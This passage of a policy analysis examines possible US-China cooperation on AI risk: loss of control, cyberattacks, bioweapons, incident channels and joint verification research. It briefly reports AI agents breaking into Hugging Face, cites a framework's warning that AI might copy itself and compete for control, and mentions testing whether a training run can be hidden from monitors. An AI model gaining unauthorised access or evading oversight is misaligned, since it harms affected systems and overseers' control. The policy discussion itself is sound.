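**Loss of control.** China's official safety framework warned in 2024 that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and Bessent lists uncontrollable agents among the threats the dialogue could cover. CNA quotes Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. Neither government would need to persuade the other that the risk exists, but these statements do not show that either would give up capability to reduce it.

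**Cyberattacks.** Each government treats the other country's models as a threat. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. Bessent said in November that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, but it was OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. To investigate that attack, Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful.

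The United States and China would both gain from fewer accidents and fewer attacks by criminals. Neither is likely to give up its own cyber operations, so an agreement would have to cover accidents and criminals without restricting most of what the two states do to each other.

**Biological weapons.** Neither government wants terrorists to have a model that helps them make a pathogen, and a state gains little from allowing it. The two governments' interests overlap most clearly here, but acting on them would require more change from Chinese companies than from American ones. Keeping dangerous models away from non-state groups means not publishing the models' weights. Most leading Chinese companies publish theirs, while American companies already keep their best models closed. DeepSeek's new policy on withholding its most advanced weights suggests that this difference may shrink.

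### What earlier agreements achieved

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was the first in which China said that humans should control their use. It required no verifiable change, and neither country probably gave up anything it wanted. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who called the statement an important point of convergence but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems. Such integration would be compatible with the statement, since an AI system can analyse warnings and recommend a response while a human makes the final decision.

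The statement gave later negotiators something to build on. Two years later, under a different American president, the understanding Bessent described extended the principle from nuclear weapons to major military operations. Experts have also used the statement as a starting point for more precise proposals. But it did not keep the wider AI talks going, and the two governments had to launch a dialogue again in 2026.

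Emergency channels have a mixed record. China suspended several military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel helps only if both governments want to use it during a crisis, when they are most likely to be angry with each other.

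An AI incident channel might work better if technical staff ran it and used it routinely for smaller events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks it could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September summit produced. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

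### First steps that would reveal little

The incident channel still lacks most of what it needs to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing them on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

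A high threshold for issuing a warning would protect secrets but could delay the warning until after the damage. Lowering it would give both sides practice but reveal more about their companies' failures.

Military experts have proposed equally modest steps. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants both governments to rule out AI attacks on nuclear command systems and to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. A shared definition of human control would settle much of what Bessent's two versions leave open, and the two governments could write it without showing each other their weapons.

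Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, has drafted a plan for such talks with help from OpenAI's Astra model. His *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would have Bessent and He Lifeng lead quarterly meetings in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with working groups continuing between meetings. The agenda includes catastrophic biological risks and joint research. Bishop doubts that current politics would allow the plan.

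Joint research could include testing the verification tools. American and Chinese engineers could set up a rack of older chips in a neutral country, run an open-weight model on it, and try to hide a training run from power meters and network taps. Neither side would have to reveal its best chips, its models or the location of a data centre. American and Soviet scientists did something comparable in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods.

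Such a project would address the Chinese fear of backdoors, because Chinese engineers could take the equipment apart and help design its replacement. It could also proceed in the years before a treaty, which matters if Harack and colleagues are right that adequate checks on data centres need about five years of serious work. Both teams would have a reason to hide their best methods of evasion, so others would still need to test any tool that survived their attacks. Export rules might also stop American engineers from sharing some designs, in which case Washington would have to grant an exception before the work could begin.
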